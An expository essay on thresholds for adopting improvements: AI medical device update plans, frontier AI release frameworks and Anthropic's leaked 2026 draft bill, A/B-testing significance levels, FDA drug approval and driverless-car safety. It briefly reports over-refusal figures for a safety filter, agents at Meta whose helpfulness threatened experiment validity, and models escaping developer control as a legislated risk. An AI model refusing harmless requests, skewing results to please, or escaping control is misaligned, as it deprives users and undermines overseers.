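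The average gain per accepted update was 1.8 times as high under the gate as under the simple rule, but a gate can raise that average by rejecting small gains. If the gate accepted fewer than 56% as many updates as the simple rule, its total benefit was smaller. Sunaryono's pass mark for the experiment required only five acceptances per hundred decisions, so a gate could meet it while rejecting most improvements.

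### Approving the method of updating

The FDA can now approve a device together with a method for updating it. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test them, sets the acceptance criteria and assesses the risks and benefits. A change that follows the plan needs no new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the guidance's recommendations as nonbinding. The guidance recommends that makers record a change that fails its criteria and not implement it, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on certifying retrained models.

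The gate therefore still exists, but the maker operates it under terms the regulator has approved. This removes the wait for a new review, but not the wait for test data. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, reviews could delay improvements to surgical software that learns from use.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data the maker had not used for training. In subgroups of patients, it could be worse than the previous version by no more than a tolerated loss. The fixed targets protect against gradual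 deterioration overall, but the subgroup test resembles Reset, so if later updates use the same test, accuracy for a particular group could slip a little each time.

Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues call this a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and say that the barriers to using the plans are still unidentified.

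Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, of which the FDA had cleared 22 in 2025. The 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 add up to more than the three-year total of Dabek and colleagues, so either a count is wrong or the definitions differ. The radiology review found that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for nine of the 34. Even on the highest of these counts, five out of six newly authorised devices had no plan.

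Plans also make updates harder to count. A change made under a plan doesn't produce a new FDA approval, so a survey like the one by Wu and colleagues at Stanford would miss it. The public summaries of radiology plans omit what drop in performance would trigger retraining. Outsiders can therefore see that a device may be updated, but not whether the maker has improved it or how long an improvement was delayed.

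The European Union's AI Act similarly does not count retraining a high-risk AI system as a substantial modification if the maker described the retraining in the original assessment. From December 2027 at the earliest, makers will have to declare the accuracy users can expect. However, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* notes that neither the Act nor the FDA's plans explicitly require a claim about how often retraining will fail.

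China's medical regulator requires a new review when retraining on new data makes a statistically significant difference to performance, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. If the difference isn't significant, the maker can handle the update internally. A clear improvement therefore has to wait for the regulator, but the maker can release an update without review if it causes a decline too small to detect. A maker with a small test set will rarely find a significant difference, and several undetected declines in a row could add up, as they did under Reset.

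### One trial for several versions

The gates so far test a program's accuracy, but a more accurate program doesn't always help patients. Doctors may ignore its alerts or trust them too much. A randomised trial can measure the effect on patients, but the maker may have replaced the tested version by the time the trial ends.

*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) examines what can be learned about a new version of a program from a trial of an old one. For example, suppose a program warns doctors of sepsis when a patient's risk score exceeds 50, and a trial assigns some hospitals to use it and others to go without. If the maker later raises the threshold to 60, the trial already has results for everything the new version would do, because patients above 60 received alerts in the first group of hospitals and patients below 60 went without alerts in the second.

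Those results give a lower bound on how patients will do with a new, more accurate version if two assumptions hold. A missing alert must have the same effect whichever program is running, and an alert from a more accurate program must do at least as much good as the same alert from a less accurate one. A gate can use this bound without another trial.

Lowering the threshold to 40 is much harder to justify, because no hospital in the trial alerted doctors to patients scoring between 40 and 50. Suppose these are 4% of all patients, and 90% of them survive without an alert. With alerts, their survival rate could be anything from zero to 100% as far as the trial shows. If survival among other patients stays the same, the change could lower overall survival by up to 3.6 points or raise it by up to 0.4. A gate based on the lower bound would reject the change, and enrolling more patients in the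 same trial would not have helped.

Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several versions in one trial. If some hospitals had used a threshold of 40 from the start, there would have been no gap in the evidence. Testing two versions also lets researchers check the assumptions. If patients for whom both versions gave the same output did worse under the more accurate one, then better accuracy doesn't always help and the bound is unreliable. But each version gets fewer hospitals, and some patients receive alerts from a version that the maker may never sell.

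### Frontier models and dangers that nobody can rule out

For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, the main worry is rare and extreme harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Counting failures is little use here because, by the 3/n rule given earlier, 1,000 unsuccessful attempts to get such help from a model would not rule out a success rate of up to 0.3%. That figure also assumes that the testers resemble real attackers, who may be more skilled or more patient.

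AI developers' release conditions rest mainly on judgement. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each level. Each company tested a new model, and its leaders decided which level the model might have reached. They could release it only with the matching safeguards. Neither document set a statistical error rate, so nobody can calculate how often these gates would stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

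Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had needed. The company had not established that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. In July, OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users. It treated the agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence. That month OpenAI also postponed a model with downloadable weights to allow more safety tests, and released it in August. A developer can't recall weights once they are public, so a short wait has the option value discussed earlier.

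The two stronger sets of safeguards kept far more benefit than a refusal to release would have. A gate that can only approve or reject gives up everything a doubtful model could do, whereas a filter blocks only doubtful requests and some harmless ones that look like them. Anthropic said that Claude should refuse only on a narrow set of topics. Its researchers had tested such a filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Their prototype refused far too many harmless requests, but an improved version refused only an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The refusal figure measures the benefit lost to a safeguard on a model already in use, but nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for the weeks or months in which a finished model waits for release.

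### Who has to prove what

When evidence is weak, the outcome depends on who has to provide it. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Usual FDA review of a changed device | The maker shows that the new version is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale | The old version stays in use |
| Change control plan | The maker shows that the update meets criteria fixed in advance | The old version stays in use |
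| Anthropic's own framework in 2025 | The company shows that the model is below a danger threshold | The model needs stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's draft bill of 2026 | The government shows a court that the model poses an imminent danger | The model stays available |

State laws mostly require disclosure. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These requirements let outsiders see how a developer makes its decisions but leave those decisions to the developer.

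The draft bill in the last row became public on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential text that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case itself in a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

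Under the draft, the judge must also consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, according to a clause quoted in Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The court would still hear about that harm, because the government must prove a serious danger to get an order. But a moderate chance of a very large disaster might not count as "imminent", and then the court would never weigh the two harms against each other.

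Critics also object to how the draft would produce the evidence. Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, also relies on outside evaluators. But Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft sets no standards or licensing requirements for its evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A developer free to choose among them would be much like one that runs many tests and reports only the best result.

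Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make a blocking order harder to get than it is today. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, argues that a federal law that replaces state rules should at least be able to adapt, but the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe.

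There is a serious case for putting the burden on the government. An order against a harmless model deprives every user of its benefits at once. Officials may also block models too readily if they expect more blame for a disaster than for an unseen lost benefit. Critics of drug regulation make the same complaint. A court offers some protection against a government that uses safety as a pretext. Hashim, who opposes the draft, sees it as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has already targeted. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on security and on models that escape control.

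Anthropic defended the bill as a set of "sensible policies" it had been recommending to lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

The disagreement is partly about how often each kind of mistake would happen. If dangerous models usually show clear warning signs in tests, the government could meet the draft's standard and harmless models would reach users without delay. If the signs are usually ambiguous, as they were for Claude Opus 4, the draft would leave dangerous models available, and a rule that put the burden of proof on developers would hold back many harmless ones. Neither Stanciuc nor Hashim reports an estimate from either side of how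 much benefit would be lost by blocking or delaying a model, so a judge applying the draft would have to weigh that loss without an agreed way to measure it. Staggered releases might provide a way. When a developer gives a model to some customers months before others, researchers could compare what the two groups achieve in the meantime, as long as the developer didn't choose the first group because it was likely to benefit most.

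## Product tests at online companies

Online companies can produce the kind of evidence that the dispute over frontier models lacks. In an A/B test, a shop or streaming service shows a new version of a page to a random share of its users, leaves the rest with the old one, and compares how the two groups behave. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be due to chance comes from the change itself.

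Large companies have run thousands of these tests, and the number matters as much as the randomisation. Results differ from test to test partly because the true effects differ and partly because of chance. Each test's standard error shows how much chance contributes, so analysts can subtract that part and estimate how widely the true effects vary. They can then calculate how many improvements a threshold rejects and what those were worth, without knowing which rejected changes were improvements.

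*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual gate. A change must first beat a benchmark on stored data. It then goes into a live test, and the company launches it if the main measure improves by a statistically significant amount and other critical measures stay within expected ranges. "Significant" usually means a two-sided 5% test, which requires a gain of at least 1.96 standard errors, so a change with no effect passes 2.5% of the time. A one-sided gate with α = 0.05 is slightly looser and requires 1.645 standard errors.

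### What a 5% gate rejects

Suppose 10% of a shop's visitors buy something. The shop tests 100 changes, each on 360,000 visitors split evenly between the old version and the new, which gives a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that the true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, so half of the changes are improvements. If adopting a change costs nothing, the expected-gain rule is to adopt every change with a positive result. The table compares that rule with a gate at α = 0.05. Gains are in percentage points of the purchase rate, assuming that effects add up.

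| Standard deviation of true effects | Improvements the gate rejects | Share of all improvements' benefit they carry | Total gain from adopting every positive result | Total gain with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 points | 92% | 91% | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 points | 77% | 63% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 points | 31% | 10% | 15.5 | 14.3 |

In the middle row, a change must show a gain of at least 0.16 points to pass. A change with a true gain of 0.05 points passes 13% of the time, and one with a true gain of 0.2 points passes 64% of the time. Averaged over the whole curve, the gate rejects 77% of the improvements, and the rejected ones would have added 2.5 points in total. But no rule could have adopted them all without also adopting harmful changes. Adopting every change with a positive result brings in 3.4 points of improvement and 0.6 points of harm, a net gain of 2.8 points, compared with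 1.4 points under the gate.

That cost depends on r, the spread of the true effects divided by the standard error. If the gate requires a result z standard errors above zero, it keeps a share

e^(−z²/(2(1 + r²)))

of what the looser rule would gain. With r = 1, the share is 51% for z = 1.645 and 38% for the more common 1.96.

In the top row, the gate rejects 46 of the 50 improvements, but the shop forgoes only 0.17 points because they are so small and so hard to tell from harmful changes. In the bottom row, the gate rejects only the smaller improvements and approves the larger ones, which matter more. The shop loses the most in the middle row, where a typical improvement is about as large as the noise.

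A few large improvements raise the share of the total gain that the gate keeps. If the shop in the top row also tested two changes worth one point each, the gate would approve both, since each effect is ten standard errors above zero. The gate would then keep about 92% of the total gain, even though it would reject nearly all of the small improvements.

### Small effects at Netflix, rare large ones at Bing

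*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) fitted bell curves to the effects in three of Netflix's testing programmes and found them centred near zero with considerable spread. For one programme, with tests of 5 million users, the best one-sided error level was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In a simulated example with similar effects, the usual rule missed up to nearly 80% of the achievable gain, depending on the numbers of users and ideas. The formula above gives a similar loss, 78%, when the true effects spread half as widely as the noise and z is 1.96.

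Sudijono and colleagues also calculated that a 5% significance level is justified only if losses count about 60 times as much as gains, or if each launch costs about nine times the size of the average effect. They equate that cost with roughly a year's work for several engineers or data scientists, which they consider realistic for some ideas but not others. Netflix keeps the scale of its effects secret, so outsiders can't check the conversion.

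Their other recommendation is to run many more tests, each on fewer users. With 250 million users to divide among tests that cost nothing to run, the best number of tests was several orders of magnitude higher than Netflix's current number. This result assumes an enormous supply of new ideas as good as the current ones, and they acknowledge that the quality might fall.

The data from Microsoft's search engine Bing look very different. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analysed 1,466 tests with an average of about 19 million users each. Their main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036%, roughly what chance alone would produce given the average standard error of 0.029%. But the largest effect was 1.5%, about fifty times that standard error. A bell curve can't produce both, so they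 fitted a distribution with very fat tails, in which very large effects are rare but not negligible. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a later version of the paper in which the top 2% of ideas account for 74.8% of the gains, so a gate that passed only those ideas would have kept most of the benefit.

Azevedo and colleagues would adopt a change whenever its expected effect is positive, after shrinking the measured effect to allow for luck. Small tests need more shrinking, so the threshold is stricter for them. The researchers estimate what Bing would gain from running smaller tests, but not from changing the threshold alone. A test on 1 million users would have 75% of the value of a test on 20 million, and spreading the same users over 20% more ideas would raise the total gain by 18.49%.

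Those extra ideas may already exist. In some areas of Bing, about a fifth of the changes engineers develop fail an offline screening and never reach a live test, and the screening scores seem to predict live results poorly. The offline screening may therefore be the gate that hurts Bing most. *Ranking by Lifts (2024)* objects that this model leaves out false discoveries and the cost of implementing changes.

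### Smaller tests for a limited number of customers

A longer test picks the better version more reliably but leaves fewer customers to benefit from that version. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, used data from 2,101 website tests to calculate the best compromise. Click rates in those tests averaged 68%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For a site that expects 100,000 visitors, they recommend showing each version to 2,284 of them. A standard test, planned for 80% power to detect a relative improvement of 2%, needs 18,468 visitors per version.

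The small test leads to the worse page being installed 10.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the standard test, but it produces 476 more clicks in total. It achieves 91% of the possible gain over choosing a page at random, while the standard test achieves 63%. Both plans install whichever page did better, even if the difference isn't statistically significant, so the 476 clicks are lost because the standard test is too large. By the formula above, keeping the incumbent unless the small test reached 1.96 standard errors would lose a further 17% of the gain after the test.

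In an advertising example with an audience of 1 million, the standard test would need 4.8 million people per group. Feit and Berman recommend 11,391 per group, which leads to the wrong decision 6.9% of the time. Their calculations assume that it costs nothing to switch.

### The case for a strict threshold

Defenders of strict thresholds assume that few of the changes tested are improvements. In a count that practitioners credit to Kohavi and Deng (2022), the success rates of experiments range from 8% to 33%, with a median of 10%. Suppose that of every hundred changes, ten are equally large improvements and ninety do nothing. With 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, eight improvements and about two useless changes pass, so roughly one in five of the changes that pass is useless. Adopting every change with a positive estimate, significant or not, would add the other two improvements and 43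 more useless changes. The additions would be a net loss if maintaining a change costs more than about 4% of what an improvement brings in.

In the middle row of the table, where every change has some effect, the strict rule does better only if maintenance costs more than about half of what the average improvement brings. The success rate can't show which row's assumptions are right, because 8% of the changes in the middle row would pass the two-sided test, close to the median success rate of 10%. The models fitted at Netflix and Bing can't show this either, because both assume a smooth distribution of effects, with no separate group of changes that do exactly nothing.

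Using examples from Expedia and the testing company Optimizely, Kohavi and Chen argue that false positives are expensive in many kinds of software. They propose extending selected tests, which reduces false positives and raises statistical power with only a small increase in running time. Sudijono and colleagues reply that most false positives have small effects. The greater worry is that engineers will build on a false discovery, but a company can adopt a doubtful change and still reserve further investment for well-proven ones. Sudijono and colleagues found little research on how much false positives hold back later innovation.

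The tests also overstate the gains of the changes that pass. In the middle row, these changes appear to gain 0.23 points on average but actually gain 0.12. With that bell curve, their measured gains are twice the true ones at any threshold, so a stricter threshold doesn't correct the error. Shrinking the estimates does, and in 2024 the team in charge of one part of Amazon's site began to base launches on shrunken estimates.

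In *Rewarding Noise*, Kessler (2026) compared five months before the switch with the same five months a year later. Product teams ran about 15% fewer tests, the typical standard error fell by over 30%, and the true effects of the changes they tested varied more. Launches fell by more than half, but the estimated value of testing rose by about 60%. Kessler's explanation is that teams credited for raw measured gains could benefit from running many noisy tests of minor ideas. Once they got less credit for luck, they did better by running fewer, more ambitious tests.

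The 60% figure comes from a fitted model that sets maintenance costs at zero. Amazon also changed its launch criteria at the same time as its estimates, so the cause is uncertain. On another part of the site that kept the raw estimates, the number of tests rose and precision hardly changed, which makes a company-wide trend less likely. A fall in adoptions is therefore weak evidence of under-deployment if the gate also changes what people propose.

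### Harm to other measures, and stopping early

A test may also miss harm that it can't measure precisely. Bing's engineers consider long-term use more important than search success, but they base most launches on short-term measures because long-term ones are hard to change. The average standard error for one long-term measure was 0.158%, and matching the precision of the search-success measure would take about 30 times as many users.

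A stricter threshold on the main measure doesn't prevent such harm, so many companies add guardrails, secondary measures that a change may not worsen by more than a tolerated amount. Each guardrail is another chance to reject a good change. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics (2024)* simulated a guardrail combined with a separate test for deterioration. A harmless change passed 79% of the time when the test was planned for 80% power, and 93% of the time when it was planned for 95%. With five independent guardrails, a harmless change would pass all of them 31% of the time at 80% planned power and 69% at 95%. The higher power requires about 1.75 times as many users. Related measures tend to pass or fail together, so the real losses are probably smaller, but a few underpowered guardrails can still block more improvements than a move from 95% to 99% confidence on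 the main measure.

Continuous monitoring limits harm during a test. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences (2022)* reanalysed three Netflix experiments with confidence sequences, which allow constant checking of the results. Netflix wants to shut off harmful changes quickly and release good ones early. Constant checking sacrifices some statistical power, but a 2026 method by Holmes and Walker reduces that loss.

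### Changes proposed by AI

AI can supply far more candidate changes without increasing the number of customers available to test them. Suppose the shop in the middle row tests 1,000 changes instead of 100, all drawn from the same bell curve, and divides the same visitors among them. The standard error roughly triples. Adopting every positive result would gain 12.0 points instead of 2.8, while using the gate would gain 3.5 instead of 1.4. The gain lost to the gate would therefore grow sixfold, from 1.4 points to 8.5.

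The extra changes may not be as good, however. In Kessler's model, teams that get credit for raw measured gains respond to cheaper testing by running as many tests as they can on the least ambitious ideas. A company that loosened its threshold for many such ideas would mostly adopt changes whose measured gains were noise. Before choosing a threshold for AI-generated changes, a company would need to estimate the spread of their effects separately.

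Companies have so far kept the test separate from the AI. *A/B Agent (2026)* describes a system that writes strategies for recommending content, which are then compared with expert-designed strategies in ordinary live tests. At Meta, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, let AI agents help run experiments but left the statistics to conventional software. They report that the agents' tendency to be helpful threatened the validity of the results, and that staff mostly wanted help finding information rather than automated decisions.

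*SimGym (2026)* uses AI-simulated shoppers to try out two versions of a shop before real customers see either. The paper argues that the constraints of live testing push merchants towards safe, incremental changes, so bold designs never reach a live test. It also reports that the simulated shoppers reliably predict the results of live tests. If that holds for unusual designs, merchants could try bolder ideas without risking sales, though a certificate would still require tests on real customers.

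### From reversible changes to permanent ones

An online shop can restore an old page within minutes, and its small mistakes average out over hundreds of adoptions. An organisation that makes one large, permanent decision every few years has neither protection, so it can't simply copy the shop's error level of nearly 0.5.

In the middle row of the table, a 5% gate becomes the best choice if each adoption has a fixed cost equal to 0.08 points, about as much as the average improvement gains. Rebuilding a database might cost that much, but moving a button would not. The 5% gate is also best without this cost if the average candidate does 0.16 points of harm, in which case only one candidate in twenty is an improvement.

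Both inputs have to come from the organisation's own field. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying Bing's results to newer products or to anti-poverty programmes. For experiments unlike any in the company's records, Sudijono and colleagues suggest either using an ordinary significance test or adopting any change with a positive result, which minimises worst-case regret. These two rules give opposite answers when a gain is too small to be statistically significant, so product tests offer little guidance to an organisation without a record of similar decisions.

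Rare, severe harm is also hard to rule out. By the 3/n rule, even if the new version injured none of the 180,000 people who saw it in the shop's test, the risk could still be as high as one in 60,000.

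## Medicines and automated vehicles: estimates of lives lost to waiting

Death is irreversible, so regulators of medicines and driverless cars have strong reasons to demand proof. But delay can also kill people, and researchers have tried to estimate how much harm it does in both fields.

### Drugs that Americans got late

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must show the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. The usual evidence is a randomised trial that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The FDA has traditionally wanted two such trials. A useless drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts, but an effective drug with a 90% chance of passing each trial would fail at least one 19% of the time.

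Until 1962, companies only had to show that a drug was safe. That year Congress also required them to prove that it worked, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. New chemical entities, drugs built on a substance nobody had sold before, averaged 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones. He used consumer surplus, the most that buyers would pay for something minus what they actually pay, and supplemented it with experts' ratings of drugs. The lost benefits far exceeded the savings, and the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, put the net cost at $300–400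 million a year in sickness and death that the withheld drugs could have prevented, but neither figure is a count of deaths.

The estimate depends on how many drugs would have appeared without the law. The number might have fallen anyway, because thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious and chemists may already have found the drugs that were easiest to discover. Economists later compared the United States with Britain, where the drug industry worked with the same science under looser rules. The law can explain only the part of the American decline that did not also occur in Britain.

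Consumer surplus is also an awkward measure of health. It treats a drug as valuable if doctors and patients want it, but Congress passed the law because it doubted they could tell which drugs worked. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) commented on Peltzman's analysis in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, and the argument over his methods continued for years.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs that reached Britain and the United States in the decade after the law and found that more of them had reached Britain first. This "drug lag" is direct evidence of late adoption and doesn't depend on a model of how many drugs companies would have invented. It doesn't show how many lives were lost to the delay, because some of the drugs did harm. Americans missed any benefit from practolol, a heart drug that British doctors began prescribing in 1970, but they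 also avoided the injuries it caused. Practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later.

### A different error level for each disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what error level would do patients the least harm. Patients suffer side effects for no benefit when the FDA approves an ineffective drug, and they stay ill when it rejects an effective one. For 25 of the most lethal diseases, they weighed these two harms using data on the burden of each disease in the United States, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

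In the working-paper version of the study, the best error level was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and which the study assumes has no existing therapy. It was 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The usual 2.5% is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

The table shows what these levels would mean for a trial of fixed size that has 90% power at 2.5%. The last column uses the formula for the best error level given earlier and assumes that half of the drugs tested work. It shows how bad approving a useless drug must be, compared with missing an effective one, for that level to be best. (The original model also adjusts the size of the trial, so its own cost ratios differ.)

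| Error level | Useless drugs approved, per 1,000 tested | Effective drugs missed, per 1,000 tested | Harm of a useless drug relative to a missed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.9% (pancreatic cancer) | 279 | 4 | 1/29 |
| 2.5% (usual standard) | 25 | 100 | 3 |
| 1.2% (prostate cancer) | 12 | 163 | 8 |

A looser level also shortens the wait. At 27.9%, a trial with a third as many patients would still have 90% power.

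The case for a 27.9% threshold is weaker if few candidate drugs work. If only one in ten is effective, the threshold is justified only if missing an effective drug is about 260 times as bad as approving a useless one. Regulators would approve about 25 useless drugs for every ten effective ones, and doctors would struggle to tell them apart. The threshold could also attract more useless drugs, because by Tetenov's figures for an average late-stage trial, testing a useless drug becomes profitable at 14.9%.

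The figure for pancreatic cancer is best read as evidence that a single level for all diseases is wrong, and in which direction, rather than as a level ready for a regulator to adopt. If a regulator announced it, companies would change what they submit.

### What happened when the FDA moved faster

A regulator can shorten the wait without accepting weaker evidence if part of the delay comes from applications sitting in a queue. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency agreed to deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had cut short at most 56,000 years of life, which they considered an extreme upper limit. Even the low estimate of the years saved is more than twice that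 limit.

The FDA also began to accept weaker evidence for some serious diseases. Under accelerated approval, which also dates from 1992, a company can, for example, sell a cancer drug on evidence that it shrinks tumours, but must run a further trial to find out whether patients live longer or better. Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017, and reported in 2024 that 20 of them (43%) had shown such a benefit in the further trials. Patients got the drugs for those uses years earlier than if the FDA had waited for the trials. Patients who took drugs for the other uses may have risked serious side effects and gained nothing, although some of the trials were still running, and a drug that hasn't shown a benefit may still have one.

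The Covid vaccines are the most favourable case for faster approval. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper that applies a similar cost-benefit approach to recent changes in drug regulation, concludes that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". But the first two vaccines had each passed a randomised trial with at least 30,000 participants, so their success mainly supports collecting and reviewing evidence quickly. Before the vaccines arrived, people also turned to unproven treatments outside the FDA's control. Estimates that assume patients take nothing while they wait leave out the harm from those treatments.

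### How far a car must drive

For driverless cars, the incumbent is the human driver. In 2013, US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

Automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence, by the 3/p rule, that their death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would fail the test if a single death occurred.

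Showing that the cars are safer than people takes much longer. The last column of the table gives the miles needed to detect a 20% improvement at a 5% error level with 80% power.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
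| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. If regulators tolerated a death rate up to 20% above that of human drivers, certifying the same improvement would take about 2.8 billion miles, still far more than developers could drive before release. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving alone.

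The test distance needed falls sharply if the cars are much safer than people. A fleet with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would have an 87% chance of passing a test of about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths.

Kalra and Paddock also assume that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher objects that any company building a car would take precautions that justify some confidence in it before testing, and that test miles then add to that confidence. The researcher concedes, however, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on how confident people were at the start.

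### Early and late introduction

If nobody can certify automated cars before release, one option is to wait until they are nearly perfect. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a model for exploring how many lives could be lost by waiting. The user enters assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly they will switch to automated cars, how safe those cars are at first, and how fast automated and human-driven cars improve. The model then calculates annual deaths with and without automated cars. It does not predict which assumptions are right.

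RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they examined.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they cover 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting therefore results in about 520,000 more deaths in this pair. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* found no future in which waiting for cars 75% or 90% safer than people reduced deaths in the long run. Waiting left the total similar at best and added more than half a million deaths at worst. Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, though RAND states that neither the spouse nor the company influenced the work.

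The early cars' small safety advantage over people accounts for hardly any of the 520,000 lives saved. If cars that are 10% safer cover 2% of all miles, they prevent about 75 of the roughly 37,000 deaths a year. Cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles prevent about 27,000. Early introduction saves more lives because it starts the slow replacement of human-driven cars 20 years sooner, and because, in the model, cars improve faster once people use them. The early cars become 90% safer in 2035, five years before the late ones go on sale. If developers could reach that standard by 2035 without selling any cars, regulators could approve the cars then, and fewer people would die because of the wait.

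### The driverless record in 2026

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, has now driven enough miles to test some of these assumptions. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same cities. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

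| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Crashes in which an airbag opened | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

These are the company's own figures, but outsiders have checked an earlier part of the record. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Companies must report even trivial contacts to the federal government, but human drivers often don't report real crashes to the police, so the researchers read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

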